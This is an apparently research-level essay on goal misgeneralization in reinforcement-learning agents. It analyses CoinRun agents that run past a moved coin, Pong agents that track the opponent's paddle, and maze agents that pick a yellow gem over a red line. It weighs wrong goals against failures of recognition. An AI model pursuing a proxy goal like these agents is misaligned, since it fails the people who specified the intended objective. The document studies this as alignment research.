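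The *HackAtari* paper presents *Pong*, like CoinRun, as a case of misalignment, in which agents learned to follow the opponent instead of the ball. But the agents may still be trying to return the ball and judging its height from the opponent's paddle. That would be a fault in how they register the ball's position rather than a new goal or complete blindness to the ball.

The scores also fit an agent whose goal is to line up with the opponent's paddle. Researchers could try to distinguish this agent from one that uses the opponent to locate the ball by watching how it moves when the ball is flying away or out of play. Only an agent that wants to line up with the opponent has a reason to copy the opponent's movements then.

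Maps of which pixels influenced the agent's decisions highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, so they did not reveal the problem. Such a map shows that the opponent's paddle matters but not what the agent uses it for.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the inputs. They built agents that first list the objects on the screen, then calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and only then choose an action. A person can delete any of these relations. When the researchers removed the distance to the opponent, the agent had to use the ball's position. The success of this change fits the view that the original agent was using the wrong cue, although an agent trained without that cue could also have learned a different goal.

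### Changes that leave navigation intact

An agent that fails to detect its target will move competently past it only if it can still detect everything it needs to move, can keep playing without the target, and has something else to do. Recoloring one object can meet these conditions if the object is a destination, like the coin in CoinRun or the objects in a maze, but not if it is the boxer the agent controls or a ball the agent must hit to stay in the game.

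Among the Atari recolorings, *Freeway* with black cars comes closest to a case of a wrong goal. The PPO agent still crossed the road 25 times, down from 31, so it could clearly find its way. If it was hitting more cars, it could have been indifferent to them or worse at detecting them, as with the buzzsaws in CoinRun. The agents with two-valued masks performed as well as before, which favors the explanation that the black cars were harder to detect.

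Moving an object can also cause a miss, even though the object looks the same. A convolutional filter responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears, but the ordinary layers that follow have separate weights for each position, and the weights for the new position may never have been trained on that signal. Moving the shields in *Space Invaders* by three pixels, which people often do not notice, cut the average score of an agent trained with an older algorithm, deep Q-learning, from 4,173 to 475. The PPO agent's score fell far less, so the effect depends on the network as well as the move.

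A change that breaks a substitute cue, as in *Pong*, can have the same result. The agent steers precisely, but to the wrong place, where the cue indicates the target should be.

Changes to the whole picture usually impair navigation too, but a mild change might not. If a filter's output must exceed a threshold to affect later layers, slightly lower contrast will eliminate the weakest signals first. The agent could then miss a small or faint target while still detecting the walls and floor, and it would pass the target without showing any sign of a vision problem.

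## The coin that was moved in CoinRun

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization comes from the platform game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary levels, then moved the coin without changing how it looked. The agents ran past it to the end of the level.

### The experiment

In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Touching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the level. The agents trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their recordings, *coinrun videos*, show the same behavior until the level times out with zero reward.

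The network's view scrolls with the character, so a coin comes on screen only when the character gets close to it. For most of a long training level no coin is visible, and the agent has to run right anyway to earn the reward. Training therefore teaches any successful agent to run right when it recognizes no coin. Even an agent with the intended goal will run past a moved coin that it fails to recognize, just as the warehouse cart drove to the door. The network also has no memory and receives one frame at a time, so it can respond to a coin only while the coin is on screen.

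Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to "move right" rather than to move to the coin. They note that other objectives might also explain the behavior, and that a plausible proxy was enough for their purposes. In their introduction, they also raise the possibility that the agent failed to recognize the moved coin. The later paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) leaves out this possibility and presents it as fact that the agent learned the goal "go to the end of the level".

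### A few random coins in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels, some with the coin at the end and some with it in a random place. When just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran to the end without the coin much less often. Raising that percentage reduced these failures further.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each level collected coins anywhere in the test levels, including parts where it had never encountered one. The view is centered on the character, so a coin in the middle of a level can look much like one slightly short of the end. In the new training levels, the coin no longer always stood beside the end wall. Separating the coin from the wall therefore seems to have mattered more than placing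 coins in every part of the level.

Both results show how to prevent the problem, but they don't show whether the original agent failed to recognize the moved coin or failed to value it, because training with randomly placed coins teaches both at once. The small number of random levels needed doesn't settle the question either, because these agents trained on the mixture from the start. Their success doesn't show that an agent trained only on fixed coins could already recognize a moved one.

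*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a formal definition of intention to compare the agents in the replication. Roughly, an agent intends to get the coin if guaranteeing it the coin would change what it does. When a coin is directly in front of it, the agent trained on varied levels stops heading for the end of the level, so it counts as intending to get the coin. The agent trained on ordinary levels keeps heading for the end, so it does not. But an agent that failed to recognize the coin would also keep going, and would be judged not to intend to get the coin even if that were its goal.

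### Coins collected by accident

Both teams measured an invisible-object baseline, but they got slightly different answers.

Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than the baseline predicted, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. This suggests that seeing the coin sometimes drew the agent toward it, which would require the agent to recognize it at least occasionally. But they counted a miss only if the agent also reached the end of the level, not if it died or got stuck first, so part of the difference may come from how the baseline treats such levels.

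In the replication, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Shah and colleagues concluded that the agent got its coins by running into them on the way to the end of the level. They averaged results across 1,000 levels. If the agent collects about half the coins, the difference between two samples of 1,000 levels has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a weak attraction to the coin could easily have been missed. The two baseline results may therefore be compatible.

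We can use the replication to estimate how complete the agent's blindness would have to be. If the agent wants the coin, recognizes it with probability r and has a baseline of b, the formula for the cart implies that drawing the coin raises its success rate by

$$r(1-b).$$

If b is 0.5 and the true difference is at most 0.044, r is at most about 0.09. An agent with the right goal would then have to overlook the coin in at least nine levels out of ten. That is a high failure rate for an object that looks the same as before, but it is possible if the network learned to detect coins only beside a wall.

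In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline, a script that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. They trained an agent on the standard levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and the script in 55.50 percent.

With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that the agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. A character that survives longer passes more coins and touches more of them by accident, even if the agent can't recognize coins.

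The script is a weaker control than an invisible coin because it differs from the agent in how long it survives and how it jumps, whereas making the coin invisible changes only whether the agent can see it. The 3.63 points are therefore compatible with a small attraction to the coin, or even a small tendency to avoid it. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from that of Langosco and colleagues, one of whom confirmed to them that the earlier paper had used a different baseline.

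They also examined individual levels. In one, the agent jumped against the right wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind it. They conclude that it was clearly following the goal of going right. The behavior rules out an agent that both recognized the coin and wanted it, since such an agent had plenty of time to turn around. But it doesn't show whether the agent failed to recognize the coin or didn't want it.

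Armstrong and colleagues then built an agent that did turn around. They gave a proprietary algorithm called ACE frames from the start of 50 test levels, but no rewards from those levels. ACE compared these frames with rewarded and unrewarded frames from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose the coin function. After 100,000 more training steps on test levels, with the chosen function supplying the reward, the agent collected 71.70 percent of coins. The frames evidently contained enough information to identify a moved coin. But this agent had trained with moved coins, so its success is not evidence that the standard agent could recognize them.

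### What the critic registered

A presence-absence contrast measures how an agent's outputs change when researchers remove one object from an otherwise identical observation. Langosco and colleagues made this kind of comparison using the critic's average estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

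The critic gave a high value estimate next to the end wall even when there was no coin there. This is good evidence that, at the end of a level, it responded to something other than the coin.

The result is harder to interpret in the middle of a level, because detecting a coin there should change the estimate only modestly. Training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 90 percent of its full value (0.999¹⁰⁰), and one 10 steps away about 99 percent. If a critic detected a coin 10 steps ahead when it would otherwise have predicted one 100 steps ahead, its estimate should rise by about a tenth. It should rise further if reaching the nearer coin required fewer dangerous jumps. An effect of that size could be hard to find in averages over very different levels, especially if the estimate rose in some frames and fell in others.

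Langosco and colleagues also mapped how sensitive the critic's estimate was to small changes in each pixel. The end wall stood out in these maps, and the coin occasionally did too. They concluded that the wall appeared more important but that the coin might still matter somewhat. So some of the coin's pixels may have influenced the critic even though the coin as a whole did not measurably change its average estimate.

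Even if the critic's output did not depend on the coin at all, the agent might still be able to recognize the coin. The critic and the policy share a convolutional network but have separate layers after it. The shared network may encode the coin even if the critic's layers do not use that information. The policy's layers might still use it, since the critic helps train the policy but does not choose its actions.

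### A wall the agent could run through

An agent heading for the end of a level might be seeking the end wall or just moving right. In training, going to the wall led to the coin as reliably as going right did. Langosco and colleagues separated these two possibilities by letting the character pass through the wall. An agent attracted to the wall should stop there or turn back after passing it.

The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going right. If these cases are independent, an agent that stopped at the wall more than 2.6 percent of the time would have had less than a 5 percent chance of never stopping. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually stood in training, but the policy kept moving the character right.

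This is strong evidence that the policy's goal is not the wall. It also shows that findings about the critic need not apply to the policy, even when both are part of the same network. The mid-level result with the 950 images is therefore only indirect evidence about whether the coin could influence the agent's actions.

The test does not show whether the agent is indifferent to the coin or fails to recognize it. In training, whenever the coin was off screen, it was farther to the right. An agent that wanted the coin but had not found one would also have reason to keep running right, even into the wall, so its behavior there is the same under both explanations.

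### Coin detectors that depended on their surroundings

In 2021, before their paper appeared, the researchers who had moved the coin also looked for coin detectors inside a network, using the method that had found the buzzsaw detector.

In ordinary levels, one direction clearly responded to coins. In levels with moved coins, several directions responded to images containing coins, some of them together with buzzsaws or colored ground. None seemed to detect the coin independently of its surroundings. The coin also generally stopped contributing positively to the critic's estimate. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive because the network seemed sensitive to the coin, but they could not tell exactly how.

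Jacob Hilton, a member of the team that had made the blinded agent, distinguished two possible causes of the coin's lost credit in a reply. The layers before the point of measurement, the "bottom" of the network, might respond less to a moved coin, which would make the coin direction less active. Or the direction might be as active as before, but the layers after that point, the "top" of the network, might make it matter less to the critic.

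The mathematics of attribution makes the distinction clearer. Let a be the list of channel values at one position, g the critic's average sensitivity to each of those values, and u the coin direction, scaled to length 1. The credit that the critic's estimate gives to the coin direction at that position is

$$(u\cdot a)\,(u\cdot g).$$

The first factor measures how strongly the network detects a coin there, and the second measures how much that detection changes the estimate. If either factor falls to 30 percent of its usual value and the other stays the same, the credit also falls to 30 percent. The published attributions contained only the product of the two factors. Hilton thought the cause was probably a mixture of both and suggested checking.

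A fall in the first factor is a failure of recognition. A fall in the second looks like a change in valuation, but it could also be a later recognition failure, if the top of the network classifies the signal as a coin only when a wall is near it.

Hilton raised three other problems with the analysis:

- The network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels used a newer version without the two gray squares that show the character's speed. The network therefore faced a change in rendering as well as a change in the coin's position, and either could have disturbed its detectors.
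- The researchers had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the directions and to measure their credit. The old coin direction might still have received some credit, but too little for the method to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the directions in ordinary levels and then measuring them in the changed ones.
- The sample images for each direction were the most extreme examples. A direction that gives coins only a little weight can still have coins in most of its top images, so a mixture of coins and buzzsaws there does not prove that the network confuses the two.

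Despite these reservations, Hilton had no doubt that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. This description fits the agent's behavior well. But his explanation of the lost credit allows that the network may have partly failed to recognize the coin, so the description does not establish what the network detected.

### From detecting a coin to acting on it

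A network can detect an object in an unfamiliar place and still fail to use it there, as with the shields moved in *Space Invaders*.

Langosco and colleagues based their network on a design called Impala. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, describe how its standard version passes information from the filters to the rest of the network. The 64-by-64 image shrinks by half three times, leaving 32 feature maps of 8 by 8 cells. The network then "flattens" these maps into a single list of 2,048 numbers and feeds the list to an ordinary layer with 256 outputs. Each output starts as a weighted sum,

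$$z_k=\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}W_{k,c,i,j}\,x_{c,i,j},$$

plus a constant, where x is the activity of map c in row i and column j. Suppose that one map detects coins. A coin in the upper left of the frame and a coin in the lower right produce the same activity, but in different cells, and the network multiplies them by different weights. About 84 percent of the parameters in this version of the network are in this one layer.

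Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the activity it multiplies:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{k,c,i,j}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,x_{c,i,j},$$

where L is the quantity that training minimizes. If the coin map is never active in some cell during training, the corresponding weights receive no adjustment from it. When a coin finally appears there, the filters detect it, but the signal passes through weights that have never learned what to do with it.

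Trumpp and colleagues measured how much position matters by shifting the characters in *Bigfish*, another game from the same collection, against a fixed background. The standard network's action probabilities changed substantially. The researchers then built a version that averages each feature map into one number before the ordinary layer, so a pattern gets the same weight wherever it appears. This version's actions changed much less. It was still somewhat sensitive to position because convolutional layers can pick up some information about position from the edges of the image.

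CoinRun keeps the character at the center of the frame, so a coin's position on screen depends on where it is relative to the character. In training, the character started on the far left and the level ended when it touched the coin, so the coin was nearly always ahead of it. The network had almost no chance to learn what to do about a coin behind the character. The scene in which the agent jumped at the right wall with the coin behind it is therefore an especially difficult test of recognition.

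A moved coin straight ahead, by contrast, can occupy the same cells as a training coin did when the character approached the end of a level, so the weights for those cells were trained on coins. Position alone does not explain why the agent runs past such a coin, but the missing wall might. In training, a coin always had a wall beside it, and filters in deeper layers combine information from larger parts of the image. A filter that responds to the coin and wall together would have worked perfectly in training but might respond weakly, or not at all, to a coin on its own. The context-dependent detectors found in 2021 fit this account, subject to Hilton's objections.

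### Asking for help

More direct evidence about the policy comes from *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, in which Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help can prevent this kind of mistake. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. They then tested the first agent on levels with randomly placed coins, but let it hand individual steps to the expert when it was uncertain, for example when none of its actions had a high probability.

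If the agent registered a coin in the middle of a level as unusual, it might be expected to ask for help there, but it rarely did. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have realized then that the coin was missing. A simpler possible explanation is that staying at the wall was unfamiliar, whether or not the agent ever registered coins, because in training the level ended when the character reached the coin beside the wall.

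The researchers then trained two controllers directly on the test levels. At each step, a controller chose whether the original agent or the expert should act. One controller received the raw image, and the other received only the activity of the original agent's second-to-last layer. The second controller could therefore react to the coin only if that layer still contained information about it.

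| What the controller received | Help requested with coin present | Help requested with coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's second-to-last layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller given the raw image called the expert when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The controller given the agent's own features called the expert near ledges, apparently without regard to the coin. This was a good strategy because many coins lay on ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

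That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The second controller learned by trial and error, and once asking near ledges worked, training put little pressure on it to find a faint coin signal. A better check would be to train a simple classifier to predict from the same features whether a coin is present. The layer also comes late in the network, so earlier layers may have detected the coin and later ones discarded the information.

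If the information is gone by the second-to-last layer, though, the coin cannot affect the agent's choice of action. The agent is then much like the one blinded to buzzsaws, except that nobody edited this network. The information may have been lost during training because the agent could collect its reward without using the coin. Training puts little pressure on a network to preserve information about an object it doesn't need, so an agent that learns to ignore an object can also become unable to detect it.

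### Blind, indifferent or both

The results rule out an agent that wants the coin and reliably recognizes it when it has been moved. Recognizing only some of the moved coins is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because an agent that wanted the coin and recognized it in, say, half of the levels would have collected many more visible coins than invisible ones. An agent with the intended goal would have to fail to recognize almost every coin away from the end wall.

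The agent may have been almost blind to coins that had been moved, and the experiment with the two controllers gives this some support. But that experiment is not evidence that the agent wanted coins, and training never required it to want them. Most plausibly, the agent learned to run right and learned little about how to recognize coins in other places or what to do about them.

This agent will therefore probably move right in similar levels. That is less certain for an agent that had the same training but recognized coins better, because none of these experiments established both that the policy had detected a moved coin and that the agent then went past it.

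## A maze agent choosing between a yellow gem and a red line

In CoinRun, the coin was always in the same place, so the agent could succeed by running right. Langosco and colleagues also ran a test in which the agent couldn't rely on position. They trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach a yellow diagonal line that was in a different place in each randomly generated maze. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both in random places, so the gem matched the training goal in color and the red line matched it in shape.

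The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which exclude mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. Similarly, in an earlier version of the experiment, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

The usual interpretation is that the agent learned to seek yellow objects when its designers wanted it to seek lines. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was supposed to collect lines. The training rewards don't show whether it was, because every rewarded object was both yellow and a line. Even if the designers did want lines, the agent may have recognized both objects and preferred the yellow one, or it may have failed to recognize the red line and gone to the gem because it saw no other candidate.

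### Objects that disappeared

The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a maze 25 squares across, each square ends up two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) sampled 100 random levels for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found that shrinking the picture erased the line completely in about half of them and the gem in about a fifth. Each remaining object occupied between one and four colored pixels.

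About half the time, the observation contained no red line for the agent to choose. The researchers therefore consider the original preference for the gem relatively weak evidence.

The shrinking also made color easier to learn than shape. A single pixel can show that an object is yellow, but three or four can hardly show whether it is a line or a gem, so an agent trained on such images had little opportunity to learn shape. In later mazes with sharper observations of 128 by 128 pixels, Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape tended to influence agents' choices more than color did.

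The yellow line must have vanished about as often during training, yet the agent still had to reach it to earn a reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned both to go to a yellow line when one was visible and to follow a search routine, such as keeping to the left wall. Such a routine would take the agent smoothly through a maze in which it recognized neither object, and an observer would count whichever one it ran into as its choice.

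The original artwork had smaller flaws too. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

### What 89 percent rules out

To see how much the disappearing objects matter, we can work out how often three imaginary agents would take the gem:

- The color-indifferent agent goes to any object it sees and chooses at random when it sees both.
- The gem-preferring agent recognizes both objects and chooses the gem when it can, but goes to the red line when it sees only the line.
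- The line-blind agent never registers red lines, even when they survive the shrinking.

We assume that the line is visible in half the levels and the gem, independently, in four fifths. We also assume an agent that recognizes neither object is equally likely to reach either one first. The last three columns show the chance that the agent takes the gem.

| Visible in the observation | Share of levels | Color-indifferent | Gem-preferring | Line-blind |
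|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 40% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gem only | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Line only | 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **All levels** | 100% | **65%** | **85%** | **90%** |

An agent indifferent to color would thus take the gem in about two thirds of levels, because the gem is easier to see. The actual agent took it in 91 of 102 trials. An indifferent agent would take the gem that often less than once in a million experiments, so color must have affected either what the agent recognized or what attracted it.

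The result hardly separates the other two agents. The margin of error on 89 percent is about six points either way, which takes in both 85 and 90. The ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.85}\right)^{91}\left(\frac{0.10}{0.15}\right)^{11}\approx 2.1,$$

so the observed count is about twice as likely from a line-blind agent as from a gem-preferring one. Someone who started at even odds should now give blindness a probability of about two thirds.

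More trials of the same kind would distinguish the two agents only slowly, because they differ only in the tenth of levels where the line is visible and the gem is not. About ten of the 102 trials should have been of this type. In ten such levels, the gem-preferring agent would go to the red line every time, while the line-blind agent would reach it first in all ten only about once in a thousand experiments. A lone-object test, where each maze contains only a red line, would separate these two agents quickly. It would not distinguish the line-blind agent from one that sees red lines but is indifferent to them, because neither has a reason to approach the line.

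These percentages are illustrations, not estimates. The visibility rates come from only 100 levels, so the margin of error is about eight points for the gem's rate and about four for the line-blind agent's 90 percent. The independence assumption affects only the gem-preferring agent's score. If the line is never visible in levels where the gem isn't, neither object is visible in 20 percent of levels, and the gem-preferring agent's score rises from 85 to 90 percent, the same as the line-blind agent's.

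### A smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a version of the maze without these problems. It was always five squares by five, so objects appeared large enough for their shapes to be visible in the agent's view. They redrew the lines and gems in eight pure colors, with each color channel either fully on or fully off. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other, and ended the trial when the agent touched either one.

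Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The speedup made it possible to train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million trials. The agents were trained in five batches of 100 and one of 512. Within a batch, the agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Every agent faced the same 1,000 new mazes in each test.

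The researchers measured capability by the average length of a trial. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, while an agent moving at random took 96. The average can be misleading, because an agent that goes straight to an object in most mazes but gets stuck in the rest can have an average of 200 steps and a median of 4. The researchers found that this rarely happened.

The researchers measured preference by counting how often an agent reached one object before the other. In a baseline test with one object invisible, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so the researchers treated 80 percent as a full preference.

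But 80 percent is also the score of an agent that cannot see the other object, which is how the researchers obtained the figure. In their version of the original test, the first agent they trained took the yellow gem before the red line in 81 percent of mazes. That result is equally consistent with an agent that recognized both objects and always aimed for the gem and with one that could not see the red line.

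### Red, green and blue lines

Most of the first 100 agents, which were trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds, strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line and remained highly capable. Several had no preference. So far, the result agreed with that of Langosco and colleagues.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and retested the same agents. Many now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had learned to value color over shape, changing one wrong color for another should have made little difference. Testing only the green line might have suggested that many of these agents cared most about shape.

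With a blue line, the agents preferred the gem, but some lost capability and took much longer to finish.

### How a red line looks in the green channel

The agent's observation is three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one for each color channel. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can locate a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. A network can weight each channel separately, whereas people can't consciously inspect the channels one at a time.

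Consider a very simple detector that adds up the three values at a pixel:

$$s = w_R R + w_G G + w_B B.$$

A real network applies many filters to patches of pixels, but three weights are enough to show the problem. On a black background, where all three color values are 0, a yellow line produces a signal of 255(w_R + w_G). Training on yellow lines can reward a large sum, but it does little to determine how the sum is split between the two weights. The weights were undetermined in the same way in the simplified model of *Pong*, where the agent could track either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

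The table gives the signal from each color for three different divisions:

| Color | R, G, B | Red channel only | Green channel only | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black background | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | 255, 255, 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Red | 255, 0, 0 | 255 | 0 | 127.5 |
| Green | 0, 255, 0 | 0 | 255 | 127.5 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three detectors respond equally strongly to yellow, so they would perform equally well in training. But the detector that uses only the green channel gives a signal of 0 for both a red line and the black background behind it. In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, an agent with this detector can detect only the gem. It will go to the gem, stepping on the red line by accident about 20 percent of the time. The agent appears to prefer yellow over red only because it can't detect the red line, so its score would be the same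 if the line were a red gem or were not drawn at all.

The same agent would detect a green line and a yellow gem equally strongly. If it prefers the line, color can't be the reason in this simple model, so the network must also respond to shape. An agent that uses only the red channel would detect the gem but not the green line, so it would go to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek use this difference to explain why agents split when the line was green. Those that mainly used the green channel chose the line, and those that mainly used the red channel chose the gem. An agent that seems to care about shape and another that seems to care about color may therefore have been equally attracted to lines but able to detect different ones.

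The case is less clear on a textured background. Wherever the texture contains some green, a red line replaces the green values with 0, leaving a dark mark in the green channel. The agent could still detect this mark, but if it learned to look for something bright, it may not treat the mark as a line or may mistake it for something else.

### Black backgrounds

If the channel explanation is right, agents should treat red and green lines roughly the same, since yellow contains both equally. With textured backgrounds, however, almost all the agents that had a preference chose the gem over the red line, while many chose the green line over the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the cause was the textures, which favor some colors over others and could make a yellow line easier to find in one channel.

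They therefore trained 100 new agents on a yellow line with a pure black background and tested them in 14 ways. The results for red and green lines against the yellow gem now looked much more alike, which supports their suspicion. A third experiment used a gray background, which makes lines of every color visible in all three channels. The difference between red and green lines also disappeared there, but many more agents lost capability.

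The agents trained on black backgrounds split roughly evenly when they chose between a red line and a green line. Many had no strong preference, as we would expect if they used both channels. Those that preferred the red line lost some capability, while those that preferred the green line did not, so black backgrounds had not removed every difference between the channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colors of the maze walls or the mouse may explain the remaining difference.

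Blue lines remain a problem for the simplest form of the explanation. A blue line on black contains no red or green, so an agent that used only those channels would see only the yellow gem and should reach it in about four steps. But the blue line slowed some agents down, so they must have detected it.

This may be because training on yellow lines teaches the network almost nothing about blue ones. The blue value, B, is 0 everywhere on a yellow line, so the line never changes the blue weight in the simple detector. Similarly, coins could not train the CoinRun network's weights for parts of the screen where no coins appeared. The blue weight depends on its random starting value and on what the network learned from other blue parts of the picture. A blue line in the test could then attract the agent, repel it or disrupt its navigation, depending on the seed.

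### Does the channel predict the choice?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked their explanation by comparing two preferences across the 100 agents trained on black. An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line, because it fails to detect the red line. An agent that relies on the red channel should have neither preference, since it can see the red line clearly.

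They fitted a straight line that predicted each agent's preference between the gem and the red line from its preference between the two colors of line. The fit accounted for 56 percent of the variation among agents (R² = 0.56), which they describe as reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected. Chance explains little of the remaining variation, because with 1,000 mazes per test it would move an agent's score by only about three percentage points in either direction. Some may come from using a straight line where the true relationship is curved, and some must come from differences in how the agents learned the task.

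Agent-8894, named after its random seed, fits the pattern especially badly. It preferred the green line to the red line, but also the red line to the yellow gem. It must therefore have detected red lines, so blindness to red does not explain its preference for green over red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it learned to recognize the line's shape and also liked green, but less than it liked lines. For most of the other agents, no comparable result shows that they detected the object they rejected.

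The regression alone can't supply this evidence. An agent that saw red lines clearly but found red unattractive would also choose the green line over the red one and the yellow gem over the red line. It would fall on the same part of the chart as an agent that used only the green channel. The correlation shows that whatever made an agent pass over the red line in one test tended to do so in the other. The RGB values give a reason to think that the cause was often a failure to detect red, but they don't show how the weights in any of these networks were divided.

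### Rare agents among 512

To look for unusual behavior, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a larger batch of 512 agents. The agents' goal was a white line on a black background. White combines full red, green and blue, so the network could rely on any one of the three channels or on a combination. The researchers measured preference and capability in 11 tests with different pairs of objects.

Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, so these two agents seem to have ignored that channel.

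Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both very strongly preferred blue lines, but they behaved differently when choosing between a red line and a green one. Agent-1278 lost its capability, as we would expect if it relied on the blue channel, where neither line would appear. Agent-410 still did well, so it could evidently detect at least one of the two lines. Its preference for blue over that line's color cannot have come from complete blindness to that color. The two agents therefore probably had nearly the same preference for different reasons, and the difference appeared only after the researchers removed the blue line.

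Even this comparison is not conclusive. If Agent-1278 used only the blue channel, it should also have preferred a white gem to a yellow line, since only the gem contains blue. Only one of the 512 agents, Agent-439, strongly preferred the white gem and remained highly capable. Agent-1278 must therefore have been doing something other than simply detecting blue. It may, for instance, have responded to blue lines but not to blue gems.

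An agent can also lose capability even when it detects the objects. Agent-9510 did much worse when the maze contained two white lines, although both were exact copies of the object it had trained on. Perhaps it was drawn to both at once and moved back and forth between them. Agent-2875 strongly preferred purple lines, but did worse than a random agent when both lines had only one bright color channel each, such as red and green. It may have needed two bright channels to recognize a line. But even an agent that recognized nothing could wander into an object, as a random agent does, so Agent-2875 probably also got stuck.

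Some agents had learned to explore the maze efficiently. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects invisible to agents trained on yellow lines, a few still ended trials in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for the random agent. The researchers do not know what method these agents used. A fairly short trial therefore does not prove that an agent saw its target, though it would be very hard for an agent to finish in the usual four steps by searching.

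These agents had the same network design, reward and training procedure, but they could still differ in which colors they detected and which they preferred. The original 89 percent figure applies to the agent that Langosco and colleagues tested. They report consistent behavior across several training seeds, but so few seeds would be unlikely to include an agent as rare as Agent-439.

### Agents trained on red

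The channel explanation failed most clearly for agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. Red appears in only one channel, so the network had no arbitrary choice to make between channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization, and tested 100 such agents with a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, both objects have the value 255 and differ only in shape. An agent that had learned to recognize lines in this channel should have gone to the yellow line.

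About half of the agents pursued the line and half pursued the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they do not know how to explain this.

In another test, the same agents were given a red line and either a green or a blue one, and some reached the red line first in more than 80 percent of mazes. These agents therefore stepped on the other line less often than they would have stepped on an invisible object, so the green and blue lines must have affected them somehow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have perceived those lines as walls.

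If so, the yellow line may have been hard to classify. It has the same red value as the training line, but it also has a green value of 255, which the agents never saw on a goal during training. A network that had learned to associate green with walls might treat the yellow line partly as a goal and partly as an obstacle, but it would not have this conflict with the red gem. The strength of the association could depend on the seed, so agents trained with different seeds would choose differently. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by gradually increasing the line's green value and measuring how the agents' outputs change.

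If the explanation is right, these agents detect a green line but mistake it for a wall. But their behavior still looks like a preference for the other object.

Agent-1983, which trained only on red lines, behaved even more strangely. It slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, and it competently went to a blue line when the other choice was green. A blue line doesn't appear in the red channel, so the agent could not have detected it there. Its network may have responded to the line's shape in several channels, including one where no goal had appeared during training.

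### A wrong goal or a limit of recognition?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek call this result goal misgeneralization and attribute it mainly to the arbitrary choice of a color channel. Their case for the name is reasonable. A red line on a black background is plainly present in the agent's observation, with the highest possible value in the red channel. The network could have used that channel, but training led it to use another. "Go to lines that are bright in the green channel" would then be a proxy goal that predicts the agent's choices. On this reading, it makes little sense to ask whether the agent would have pursued the red line if it had detected it, because the same training shaped both what the network detects and what it approaches.

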